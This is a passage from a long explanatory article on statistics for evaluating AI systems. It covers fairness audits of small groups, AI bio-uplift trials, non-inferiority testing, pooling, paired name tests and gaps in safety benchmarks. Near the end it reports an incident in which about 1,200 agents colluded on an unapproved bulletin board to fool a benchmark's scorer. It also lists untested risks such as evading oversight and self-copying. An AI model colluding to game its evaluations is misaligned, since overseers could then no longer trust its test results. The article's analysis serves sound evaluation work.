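| 1,000 | 15% | 4.6 points |
| 2,000 | 26% | 3.2 points |
| 4,000 | 45% | 2.3 points |
| 8,000 | 73% | 1.6 points |
| 12,000 | 88% | 1.3 points |

Roy and colleagues conclude that an audit needs about 8,000 patients per group to detect this gap 80% of the time. None of the benchmark's 78 groups is that large. The median group has 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, has 30.

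The columns of the table contradict each other. With 1,000 patients per group, the minimum detectable effect is 4.6 points, so the audit should find a 5-point gap more than 80% of the time, but the table lists the chance as 15%. The table also lists 73% for 8,000 patients, while the figure in the text is 80%.

The paper's own formula for the minimum detectable effect suggests an explanation. It requires about 1,300 *sick* patients per group, because healthy patients provide no information about missed cases. Depending on the disease, 17% to 38% of the simulated patients are sick, so an auditor would need 3,500 to 7,800 sick and healthy patients per group. The figure of 8,000 is reasonable for the rarer diseases, but the last column may be too optimistic because it treats every patient as sick. The main conclusion holds either way, since the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of at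 least 15 points for every characteristic when applied to the actual numbers of sick patients.

The average gap between age groups was 11 points, and it was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the minimum detectable effect for age was 33 points, and Roy and colleagues say the result is no evidence that the models treat age groups equally.

Statistical significance was also a poor guide to which gaps were largest. The gap by race was 27 points, but one racial group had only about nine sick patients, and the gap was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases. The gap by access to food was smaller, at 19 points, but was significant for all 16, because even the smaller group had 123 sick patients. Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable effect predicted much better which gaps would be significant. The formula is only a rough guide, though, since the gap by disability was significant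 for every disease despite being about half its calculated minimum. This is probably in part because the audit also tests for false alarms, which are measured among the more numerous healthy patients.

The largest gaps, between 58 and 70 points, were for combinations such as race and insurance. The researchers had not planned significance tests for these. For income combined with race, the smallest group had on average less than one sick patient, and the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 298 points, although the largest possible gap is 100.

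### Training a model to fix only the proven gaps

Developers can build the same kind of test into training. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, from November 2026, describes a method that penalizes a model for a group's gap mainly when there is strong evidence that the gap is real. The researchers compared it with six other methods on five datasets. Among the settings that at least halved the measured unfairness, the new method's predictions were the most accurate on every dataset, although its lead on the smallest one was within the margin of error. The comparison favours the method somewhat, because it uses the paper's own measure of unfairness, which counts any unproven gap as zero.

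A simulation in the same paper shows how much such a score depends on group size. The researchers set the model to correctly identify 70% of positive cases in each of several small groups, against 85% in the main group. The test detected this gap in about 9% of runs when a small group had 5 positive cases, about half of runs when it had 30, and 95% when it had 120.

In this simulation, the significance-aware method helped the smallest groups more than an ordinary penalty did, even though it holds back on correcting gaps that are not statistically significant. At similar accuracy, the ordinary penalty reduced these groups' average gap by 9 points on the training data but by only 4 on new data, because much of what it had corrected was noise. The significance-aware method reduced the gap by 10 points on the training data and 7 on new data. This is one simulation with ten runs, but it suggests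 that training a model hard to close gaps measured on a few people is not a reliable way to help their group.

For audits, the paper recommends treating a group with an unproven gap as unresolved and publishing its size, gap, interval and minimum detectable effect. The evaluator can then collect more data or combine similar groups. If there is reason to suspect harm in a group too small for any test, the paper advises examining the decision process itself, including which features the model uses and what the organisation's documents show about its practice.

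### Definitions of fairness that ignore small groups

Some formal definitions of fairness leave small groups out before anyone collects data. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) contains the best known of these, which was meant to catch discrimination that appears only when an auditor combines characteristics. For example, in a balanced population, a tool that selects all Black men, all white women and nobody else selects half of each sex and half of each race. An audit of race and sex separately would find no disparity.

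Their definition covers a very large number of possible subgroups. A model is fair if every subgroup meets the condition

(group's share of the population) × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

where γ (gamma) is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. Because the gap is multiplied by the group's size, small groups may have large gaps. With a tolerance of 0.01, the limits are:

| Group's share of the population | Largest gap allowed |
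|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points |
| 10% | 10 points |
| 2% | 50 points |
| 1% or less | Any gap |

In the city's example, Native American women are 0.7% of applicants. If the tool rejected all of them, the product would be about 0.003, less than a third of the tolerance, and the tool would still count as fair to them.

Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their definition lets an auditor ignore small groups, and they give a good reason. Without some restriction on subgroups, an auditor could define one as "the people this model got wrong", and every imperfect model would be unfair to it. They also note that an auditor can't estimate gaps in tiny groups well from a limited sample.

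But a limited sample is a reason to be unsure about a group, and under this definition the model counts as fair. Enough data will eventually let a significance test detect a large gap in a group that makes up 1% of the population, but that gap will never count under the size-weighted definition, however much data is collected. New York's 2% threshold has the same flaw.

A smaller tolerance does not solve the problem. To limit the gap to 5 points for a group that makes up 0.7% of the population, an auditor would need a tolerance of 0.00035. For a group that makes up half the population, that tolerance would limit the gap to 0.07 points, which almost any real tool would exceed. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* applied the size-weighted measure to two standard datasets and found no single tolerance that separated the groups with significant gaps from the rest.

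### Testing many groups at once

An auditor who tests many groups will get some false alarms. If a tool treats everyone equally and the auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant gap.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 14 groups, each test must then meet a level of 0.36% instead of 5%. For large groups this is a modest cost, because it raises the minimum detectable effect by about a third. A group that could show a 3-point gap can now show a 4-point gap. A small group may lose any chance of a significant result. This table gives the smallest group for which even total rejection would be significant in a one-sided exact test:

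| Tool's overall rejection rate | One group tested | 14 groups tested | 200 groups tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 people | 9 people | 12 people |
| 80% | 14 people | 26 people | 38 people |
| 90% | 29 people | 54 people | 79 people |

Two hundred groups is a realistic number. In one dataset of US incomes, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* forms more than 200 groups from just four characteristics.

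That paper and Roy and colleagues both use a less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. For each of the *m* groups tested, the auditor computes a *p*-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true gap. The auditor sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position *k* at which the *p*-value is at most 5% × *k*/*m*, and flags that group and every group before it. The threshold is easier to meet when many groups have clear gaps. In the income data, the procedure flagged about 61 of 221 groups. But if only one small group has a real gap, it still faces nearly the same threshold as under Bonferroni.

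Correcting for multiple comparisons makes sense when the auditor intends to accuse someone. But it makes "no significant difference" even weaker evidence of safety, because a stricter threshold causes the audit to miss more real gaps. An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing a short list of important groups in advance and publishing each group's uncorrected confidence interval next to the corrected result.

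### Trials of AI help with dangerous biology

Safety researchers face the same problem when they test whether AI helps beginners with biology that could be misused. They call such help *uplift*. In a typical trial, one group has AI and the internet, and a control group has only the internet.

An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It involved 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons*. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of participants' answers, and that the difference was too small to be conclusive. But "at most" claims an upper limit, which an inconclusive difference does not provide. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) warned that OpenAI's conclusion,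 and a similar one from the research organisation RAND, might overstate the results.

Later trials tested laboratory work instead of written answers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was a small pilot with people who had never worked in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, was the largest public trial when it appeared in February 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI, and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

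Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. Using the success rate observed in the control group, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They write that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of the tasks. That describes what happened in the trial, but the main result cannot rule out a substantial increase.

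The other results lean towards a benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In a combined analysis, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less trust than one planned in advance, but the estimate and its interval summarise the evidence better than "no significant difference" does.

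*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, on computer-based tasks, beginners with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). This does not contradict the laboratory trial, because answering questions well is different from carrying out laboratory work. The trial was inconclusive, so it does not prove that AI gives no help and should not outweigh the clear result on computer-based tasks. Its participants also used models from mid-2025, which are now well over a year old.

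### When a few successes matter more than the average

Most trials compare averages, which makes sense for a drug that doctors will give to thousands of ordinary patients. Averages are less useful for judging the risk of a catastrophe, which might need only one person to succeed.

Suppose that one beginner in 1,000 could complete some dangerous project without AI, and three in 1,000 could do it with AI. AI would raise the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but it would triple the expected number of successes. In a trial with 153 people, there is a 74% chance that nobody in either group would succeed. A trial would need about 7,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

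An average also mixes people who use AI well with people who barely use it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the AI to analyse. A determined attacker might use every available feature. But heavier users did no better on the one task for which the researchers could check this, so more effort alone may not produce more uplift. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

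Averages are still useful because they are harder to manipulate than a story about the single best participant, who may just have been the most talented. But a trial about catastrophic risk should also report how many people succeeded, how far the best participants got, and the highest success rate compatible with the data. Results on the intermediate steps are especially useful because many people reach those steps even when almost nobody finishes.

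### Putting the burden of proof on safety

An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, and only strong enough evidence can reject it. The evaluator who collects the least data is therefore the most likely to report no problem. A *non-inferiority test* starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is unacceptably large, so the evaluator must collect enough data to reject it. An *equivalence test* applies the same approach in both directions, to show that a group is neither much worse off nor much better off.

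Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, suggest that the test's starting assumption should depend on the auditor's aim. An outside auditor who wants to show that a model is unfair can use the ordinary test, which assumes the model is fair, with a tolerance for small gaps. A company that wants to show its own model is fair may prefer a test that assumes the model is unfair.

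For a worked example, take a tool that selects 50% of all applicants. Before the audit, the evaluator decides that a group's selection rate may be at most 5 points lower. This limit is the *margin*. The group passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for its selection rate is above 45%. (A 90% interval has a 5% chance of error at each end, and only the lower end matters here.)

| Group | Selected | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
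|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 8 (40%) | 22% to 61% | No significant difference | Not shown to be acceptable |
| 200 people | 70 (35%) | 29% to 41% | Significant difference | Not shown to be acceptable |
| 1,000 people | 490 (49%) | 46% to 52% | No significant difference | Acceptable |
| 10,000 people | 4,800 (48%) | 47% to 49% | Significant difference | Acceptable |

The ordinary test finds no significant difference for the group of 20 or the group of 1,000, although only the larger group has good evidence of fair treatment. It does find a significant difference for the group of 10,000, where the gap is real but smaller than the margin. Comparing each group's interval with 45% separates these cases. The group of 20 is unresolved because its interval includes rates on both sides of 45%, and the group of 200 fails because its whole interval is below 45%.

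The cost is a larger sample. If the tool treats the group exactly like everyone else, the evaluator needs about

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / margin²

people to have an 80% chance of showing it. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of wrongly passing a group, and 0.842 from the 80% chance of success. A margin of 10 points requires about 155 people, 5 points about 620, and 1 point about 15,500. A full equivalence test with a margin of 5 points requires about 860. If the tool's true selection rate for the group is 2 points lower, only 3 points of the margin remain, and the non-inferiority test needs about 1,700 people.

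An ordinary one-sided test would need the same 620 people to detect a true gap of 5 points 80% of the time, so requiring that many for the non-inferiority test isn't wasteful. An evaluator who tests too few people is likely to fail the non-inferiority test, but can still report "no significant difference" from the ordinary one.

Here, an evaluator who wants to declare all 14 groups acceptable needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the declaration is false only if at least one group has an unacceptable gap, and that group has at most a 5% chance of passing. But every group must pass. If each has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, all 14 will pass only 4% of the time, even when the tool is perfectly fair.

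The hardest step is choosing the margin, which can't be derived from statistics. A wide margin lets almost any system pass, so the evaluator should set and publish it before seeing the data. For dangerous biology, even a doubling of the success rate might be too much to accept. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded, ruling out a doubling would take roughly 400 people in each group, about five times as many as in the trial by Hong and colleagues. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, it would take more than 1,000 in each group. If AI made no difference but only one person in 1,000 succeeded, it would take about 26,000 in each group, far more than any laboratory could supervise for eight weeks.

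## Estimating the rate for a small group instead of dropping it

Showing that a tool treats a group acceptably can require data on hundreds of people, but New York City's example has only 17 Native American women. The auditor still has better options than leaving them out. The best is to collect more data, either by sampling more of the group or by creating test cases. If that is impossible, the auditor can borrow information from other groups or merge groups, though both replace missing data with assumptions. The last resort is evidence that doesn't depend on a sample.

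### Sampling more of the small group

Suppose a company has a million chatbot conversations, 2% of them in a minority language, and can afford to have people grade 1,000. The chatbot fails in 10% of conversations in the main language and 30% of those in the minority language. *Proportional allocation* follows the population, so the graders get 980 conversations in the main language and 20 in the other. *Equal allocation* gives them 500 of each. The approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, are:

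| Graded: main / minority language | Minority-language failure rate (30%) | Gap between languages (20 points) | Overall failure rate (10.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 / 20 | ±20 | ±20 | ±1.9 |
| 800 / 200 | ±6.4 | ±6.7 | ±2.0 |
| 500 / 500 | ±4.0 | ±4.8 | ±2.6 |

Moving 180 of the 1,000 checks to the minority language cuts its margin of error by two-thirds and has almost no effect on the overall figure.

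After oversampling, the company has to reweight the results to get the overall failure rate. With 500 conversations from each language, the unweighted average is 20%, which is far too high because half the sample comes from a language with only 2% of the traffic. Weighting each language by its share of traffic gives the correct rate, 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 30% = 10.4%.

Equal allocation is a common choice. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, splits each audit sample evenly between two groups, whatever their shares of the population. But the best split depends on what the auditor wants to estimate. *Neyman allocation* gives more cases to groups with more variable results. For a failure rate *p*, the standard deviation of a single result is √[*p*(1 − *p*)], which is 0.30 for the main language and 0.46 for the other.

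*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that, to estimate the overall rate, the number of cases checked in each group should be proportional to the group's population share times its standard deviation. This gives the minority language only 30 of the 1,000 checks. To estimate the gap between two groups, Singh and colleagues make the number proportional to the standard deviation alone, which gives the minority language about 600. An auditor who asks a statistician for the "optimal" sample could therefore get either answer, and the first allocation would leave the small group nearly untested.

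The auditor doesn't know the standard deviations in advance, so *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* starts with a pilot of ten cases per stratum. If all ten turned out the same, the stratum would seem to have no variation and get hardly any further cases. The method therefore adds half a case to each outcome, so that no failures in ten counts as a failure rate of 4.5%. The pilot results also determine how many more cases each stratum gets, so averaging all the cases together can bias the estimate. The paper instead uses the later sample to estimate only the cases outside the pilot, then adds the pilot's known results.

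Oversampling is safe only if the auditor knows each case's chance of selection. User complaints are an easy source of extra cases, but they over-represent failures. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) simulated this problem in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, using chatbot answers that users had rated. They sampled rejected answers at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias did not shrink as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

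More sampling also requires more cases to exist. The hiring auditor has already counted all 17 women, and can add real applicants only by waiting for more to apply or by pooling records with other employers.

### Creating paired test cases

An auditor who can run the system at will can test it for a group of any size. In a *paired test*, the auditor writes an application, makes a copy that differs only in a signal of group membership, such as the name, and compares the system's two answers.

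Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 24,024 such pairs to each of 14 language models. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs, advancing only the white applicant in 953 and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap in advancement rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

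McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such an imbalance. If *b* pairs favour one group and *c* favour the other, the auditor calculates

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

The result here is 186, and any result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The formula leaves out pairs with two identical answers because they don't show the direction of the gap.

Pairing also reduces the number of cases needed. Suppose the true gap is 2 percentage points and a tool's answers differ in 5.8% of pairs, as GPT-3.5-turbo's did. An auditor would need about 1,100 pairs to detect the gap 80% of the time. With unrelated applications and a tool that selects half of them, the auditor would need about 9,800 from each group.

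None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction. A vendor that switches to a new model therefore needs to test again.

### What paired tests miss

A name is only one signal of group membership. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models. They measured how the answers changed when they signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. The changes were nearly identical for Black and white users when both races were signalled in the same way, with an average correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.66 when the same race was signalled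 in different ways.

Tests that used names to signal race usually found little or no average difference in how models treated Black and white users, while tests that used dialect or explicit statements often found one. So a model can pass a name test and still treat people differently because of how they write. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes another study, by Vohra and Ravikiran, in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names was significant after correction. Whether the researchers asked for ratings or a ranking affected the results about as much as the applicants' demographics did.

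Changing only the dialect of a text is harder than changing only a name. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that the versions in a set of paired tweets used by earlier audits also differed in formality and profanity. A model that responded worse to profanity would have seemed to respond worse to the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) inserted dialect features into its prompts artificially, and acknowledges that the resulting prompts may not resemble what native speakers write.

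Paired tests also hold constant factors that may put a group at a disadvantage. Suppose a hiring tool marks down graduates of tribal colleges. Both applications in a pair list the same college, so the test shows no difference when the name changes, even though the tool rejects many real Native American applicants. A paired test measures only whether the signal itself changes the decision, so measuring how the group fares overall requires data on real applicants.

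Finally, decisions can be unstable even when the average gap is zero. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly a million AI-written résumé summaries. The facts stayed largely stable when the name changed, but the evaluative language varied, mostly in the extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this made decisions less stable in both directions, which a comparison of averages might miss.

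Auditors should therefore report both the gap and how many pairs got different answers. In the test by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3 points but gave different answers in 15% of pairs. Some of these differences may occur with any change of name, which an auditor could check by pairing two names from the same group.

### Partial pooling, step by step

Without more data, the auditor can combine the group's own result with what is known about other groups. This is *partial pooling*, also known as shrinkage. For the 17 Native American women, it works like this:

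1. Choose a starting rate. The tool selected 48% of everyone else, so the auditor starts from 0.48.
2. Decide how many cases the starting rate is worth. If it is worth 40, it counts as 0.48 × 40 = 19.2 selections among 40 imaginary applicants.
3. Add the real data, 7 selections among 17 applicants.
4. Divide the total selections by the total applicants: (7 + 19.2) / (17 + 40) = 26.2 / 57 = 0.46.

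The 46% estimate is a weighted average that gives the group's own rate of 41% a weight of 17/57, or 30%. *MESD* (2026), a method for comparing how stable a model's explanations are across groups, uses the same kind of weight.

The number 40 is an assumption about how much the tool's true selection rates differ between groups. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so that about two-thirds of groups have true rates between 40% and 56%. The group's own rate then gets a weight of

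(true spread)² / [(true spread)² + (sampling error)²] = 8² / (8² + 12²) ≈ 0.3

where 12 points is the standard error for a group of 17. An auditor can estimate the true spread from the data. If the observed rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and chance alone would produce 6, the true spread is √(10² − 6²) = 8 points. With only a few groups, though, this estimate is itself unreliable.

The danger is that pooling assumes the group is probably much like the others. If the tool's true selection rate for these women were 20%, the most likely result would be 3 selections out of 17:

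| Selected | Raw rate and 95% interval | Pooled rate and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 17 | 41% (18% to 67%) | 46% (33% to 59%) |
| 3 of 17 | 18% (4% to 43%) | 39% (27% to 52%) |
| 30 of 170 | 18% (12% to 24%) | 23% (18% to 29%) |

When the group's count is 3 of 17, pooling raises the estimate from 18% to 39%. This makes a severe disadvantage look modest, and the pooled interval excludes the true rate of 20%. With ten times as much data, the starting assumption matters much less. Publishing the raw and pooled figures side by side lets readers see that the higher one comes mostly from other people's data.

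Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*. They simulated trials of a drug that worked for most patients but not for one subgroup. The subgroup's true hazard ratio was 1, meaning no effect (lower is better), but pooling pulled the typical estimate down to between 0.79 and 0.91, depending on the method. The 95% intervals contained the true ratio only 73% to 93% of the time.

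Yet pooling correctly ranked the subgroup as the worst more often, in 63% to 67% of simulations compared with 51% for the raw estimates. This is probably because the raw estimates for other subgroups often looked worse by chance.

Pooling can reverse a conclusion. In a lymphoma trial that Wolbers and colleagues reanalysed, the raw ratio for the lowest-risk patients was 1.17, which suggests harm, while the pooled ratios ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, which suggests benefit. The raw interval, from 0.63 to 2.19, was compatible with either harm or benefit. Pooled estimates are therefore useful for deciding which groups to investigate first, but an auditor should not use them to declare that a group has passed. The result for the 17 women was unresolved at the raw estimate of 41% and remains unresolved at the pooled estimate of 46%.

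### Borrowing from the most similar groups

Pulling every group towards the same average ignores what the groups have in common. Elderly Hispanic women might have more in common with other elderly patients than with the average patient. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) use this kind of information in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. Their main test used samples of 5,000 hospital admissions of diabetes patients, divided into 32 groups by race, age and sex. In one sample, eight groups had fewer than ten cases each, and only six cases were Hispanic women over 80.

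The method first calculates the raw rate for each group. It then fits a regression in which the rate depends on race, age, sex, the exact combination of the three, and other factors such as earlier hospital visits. Groups with more data get more weight, and a penalty keeps the estimated effects small unless the data support them. With no penalty, the regression reproduces the raw rates, and with a very large one it gives every group the same rate. The researchers set the penalty by checking how well the model predicts held-out data.

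The estimates were much more accurate than raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. But simpler forms of partial pooling gave estimates that were about as accurate, so the main advantages of the regression are its intervals and the option to add explanatory factors.

The regression can also test whether a combination such as "Black women" has a problem beyond the separate effects of race and sex. Herlihy and colleagues compared a model with and without the combination, using 4,282 speech recordings. The combination seemed to matter when they treated every recording as independent (p < 0.001). But the recordings came from only 105 people, and the effect disappeared when they averaged each speaker's results first. They concluded that they couldn't tell from the data whether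 there was an extra effect. The regression also pulled the estimated error rate for Black men, the group with the most errors, towards the average.

More recent work suggests that extra information improves estimates more than pooling does. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded questions for each. Raw estimates were typically off by 8.2 percentage points, and pooling them towards a common average barely helped. Adding data on how earlier models had done on the same questions, and grouping related tasks, reduced the error to 5.9 points. A weaker source of information reduced it only to 7.2 points.

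Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, use data from other groups to learn how an automated grader's scores relate to human judgements, then correct the small group's estimate with human labels from that group. The estimate therefore isn't pulled towards other groups' rates, and its interval remains valid even if the group is unusual, provided the group has enough labels for the usual approximations to hold. The method improves on existing ones only when the relationship between the automated scores and human judgements is curved.

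Unlabelled cases can also improve estimates. In a test on hospital records, *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) used them to reduce error by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age. These methods help when cases are plentiful and labelling them is expensive. They can't improve the estimate of the 17 women's selection rate, because the auditor already knows the tool's decision on each of them.

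How to borrow information from other groups "without erasing rare groups" is still an open problem, according to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review of the field.

### Merging groups

Merging is the crudest way to borrow data from another group, because it treats the groups as identical. In the city's example, combining Native American women and men gives 18 selections out of 41, or 44%, with an interval from 28% to 60%. That interval is narrower than the one for women alone, but it applies to the rate for women and men combined.

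A merged rate can also hide opposite problems. Suppose a tool selects 4 of 20 people in one group and 20 of 30 in another. The merged rate is 24 of 50, or 48%, the same as the rate for everyone else in the city's example. The category "other" is especially risky because the groups in it may have only their small size in common.

Sometimes only the merged group has enough data for a finding. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) used more than 250,000 intensive-care admissions to look for patients about whom AI models disagree. There were enough heart patients overall for a statistically clear result. The estimate for one age group among them was high, but too uncertain for that group to count as a priority. We can conclude that the models disagree about heart patients, but the question remains unresolved for the age group.

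An auditor who merges groups should choose which ones to combine before seeing the results, have a reason to expect the system to treat them alike, and still publish each group's counts separately.

### Evidence that needs no sample

If a group has almost no members in the data, the auditor can still examine how the system makes decisions. A rule that marks down tribal colleges is evidence of a problem even if no graduate of one has applied yet. The auditor can look for such rules in the list of features, the instructions to the model and the vendor's records of how it chose its training data. They can also check whether that data included the group.

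Automated tools for this are less helpful than they seem. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the effects cancel and the selection rates look equal. To detect this, a second model predicts each person's group from how much each feature contributed to their score. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. But the second model must learn from examples, so for a group of 17 it has the same shortage of data as any other test.

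Complaints don't require a minimum sample either. One well-documented rejection can lead an auditor to a faulty rule, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a US federal judge ruled that Workday, which makes hiring software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not establish that the claims are true.

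Complaints can't show how often a problem occurs, because most people never learn why software rejected them. Complaints and suspicious features can show that a system fails a group, but finding neither is weak evidence that the system is fair, since a complex model can disadvantage a group through a combination of features that each look harmless.

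## Finding what a safety benchmark or red-team exercise did not test

Safety tests also have gaps, but these are in types of harm, languages and kinds of request. A safety test has few cases of some harm because nobody wrote more, so the gap is easier to fill than one in a hiring audit, where few members of a small group applied. But it is harder to notice, because a safety test has no equivalent of an applicant list to show what is missing.

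An evaluator can look for the gaps in five steps:

1. Compare the test's categories with an independent list of risks.
2. Compare its languages and users with those the system serves.
3. Count the cases in each category and calculate what failure rate they could rule out.
4. Count the answers the model gave to each prompt.
5. Estimate how often further testing would turn up a new type of failure.

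### Comparing the questions with a list of risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". The Code of Practice that accompanies it names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. The Code also lists abilities and tendencies that could contribute to these risks, so evaluators can use it as a checklist.

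Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, did this for six popular benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) with 194,955 questions in total. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each question with the abilities and tendencies it tests, and then decided which labels were relevant to which risk. The last column below counts only the labels closest to each risk:

| Risk | Questions counted towards it | Share of all questions | Questions with the closest labels |
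|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Offensive hacking | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 31 |

The 88.2% figure is misleading because it includes every question that tests for false statements or social bias, and getting a history question wrong is not manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

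The other totals also overstate what was tested. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 are labelled "misalignment", and most of those ask about ethical theories from philosophy exams. More than half of the CBRN total comes from a single label, the tendency to use abilities harmfully, and nearly all the questions with that label are from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The language model gave 1,852 of them this label and gave exactly as many the label for hallucination, which looks more like a quirk of the labelling than a sign that the questions test harmful behaviour.

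Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them. Collusion has since caused a real incident. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool a benchmark's automatic scorer.

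But developers may still test for a risk that has a zero in these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues go too far when they suggest that developers are "flying blind". Their own list of developers' benchmarks includes SecureBio, a biology test that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but they did not analyse it.

The percentages also depend heavily on the size of the largest benchmark. MMLU, a collection of exam questions, supplies 115,700 of the 194,955 questions. Its test has about 14,000 questions, and the larger number matches the full download, which includes nearly 100,000 practice questions meant for training. The number of questions on each risk is therefore more informative than the percentage.

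The study's accuracy check is also weak evidence about rare labels. The researchers compared the language model's labels with those of human experts on 597 questions and found good agreement overall. But a sample of that size would contain, on average, only 0.05 of the 17 questions about CBRN abilities, so the check was almost certain to miss the categories where one wrong label matters most.

A later project, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), started from the four EU risks, linked them to specific harms, and chose existing benchmarks to fit those harms. It used 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks, an average of about 300 per risk. Every risk has some questions, but the researchers acknowledge that some harms within the risks may have weak coverage or none. An evaluator should therefore check the coverage of each specific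 harm, because "loss of control" can look covered even when no question tests whether a model would copy itself to another server.

Readers are unlikely to spot such gaps on their own. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard of results. Twenty said they understood what the scores meant, but only ten said they understood what the scores did not represent.

The same comparison works for a list of test categories. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, sorts its tests into nine risk areas. Chemical and biological weapons each have an area, but nuclear and radiological weapons have none. Cyber-attacks have none either, though some tests of them could come under "security". A category can also leave out some models. The tracker has reports on 78 models, but only 20 have a result for cheating on tasks.

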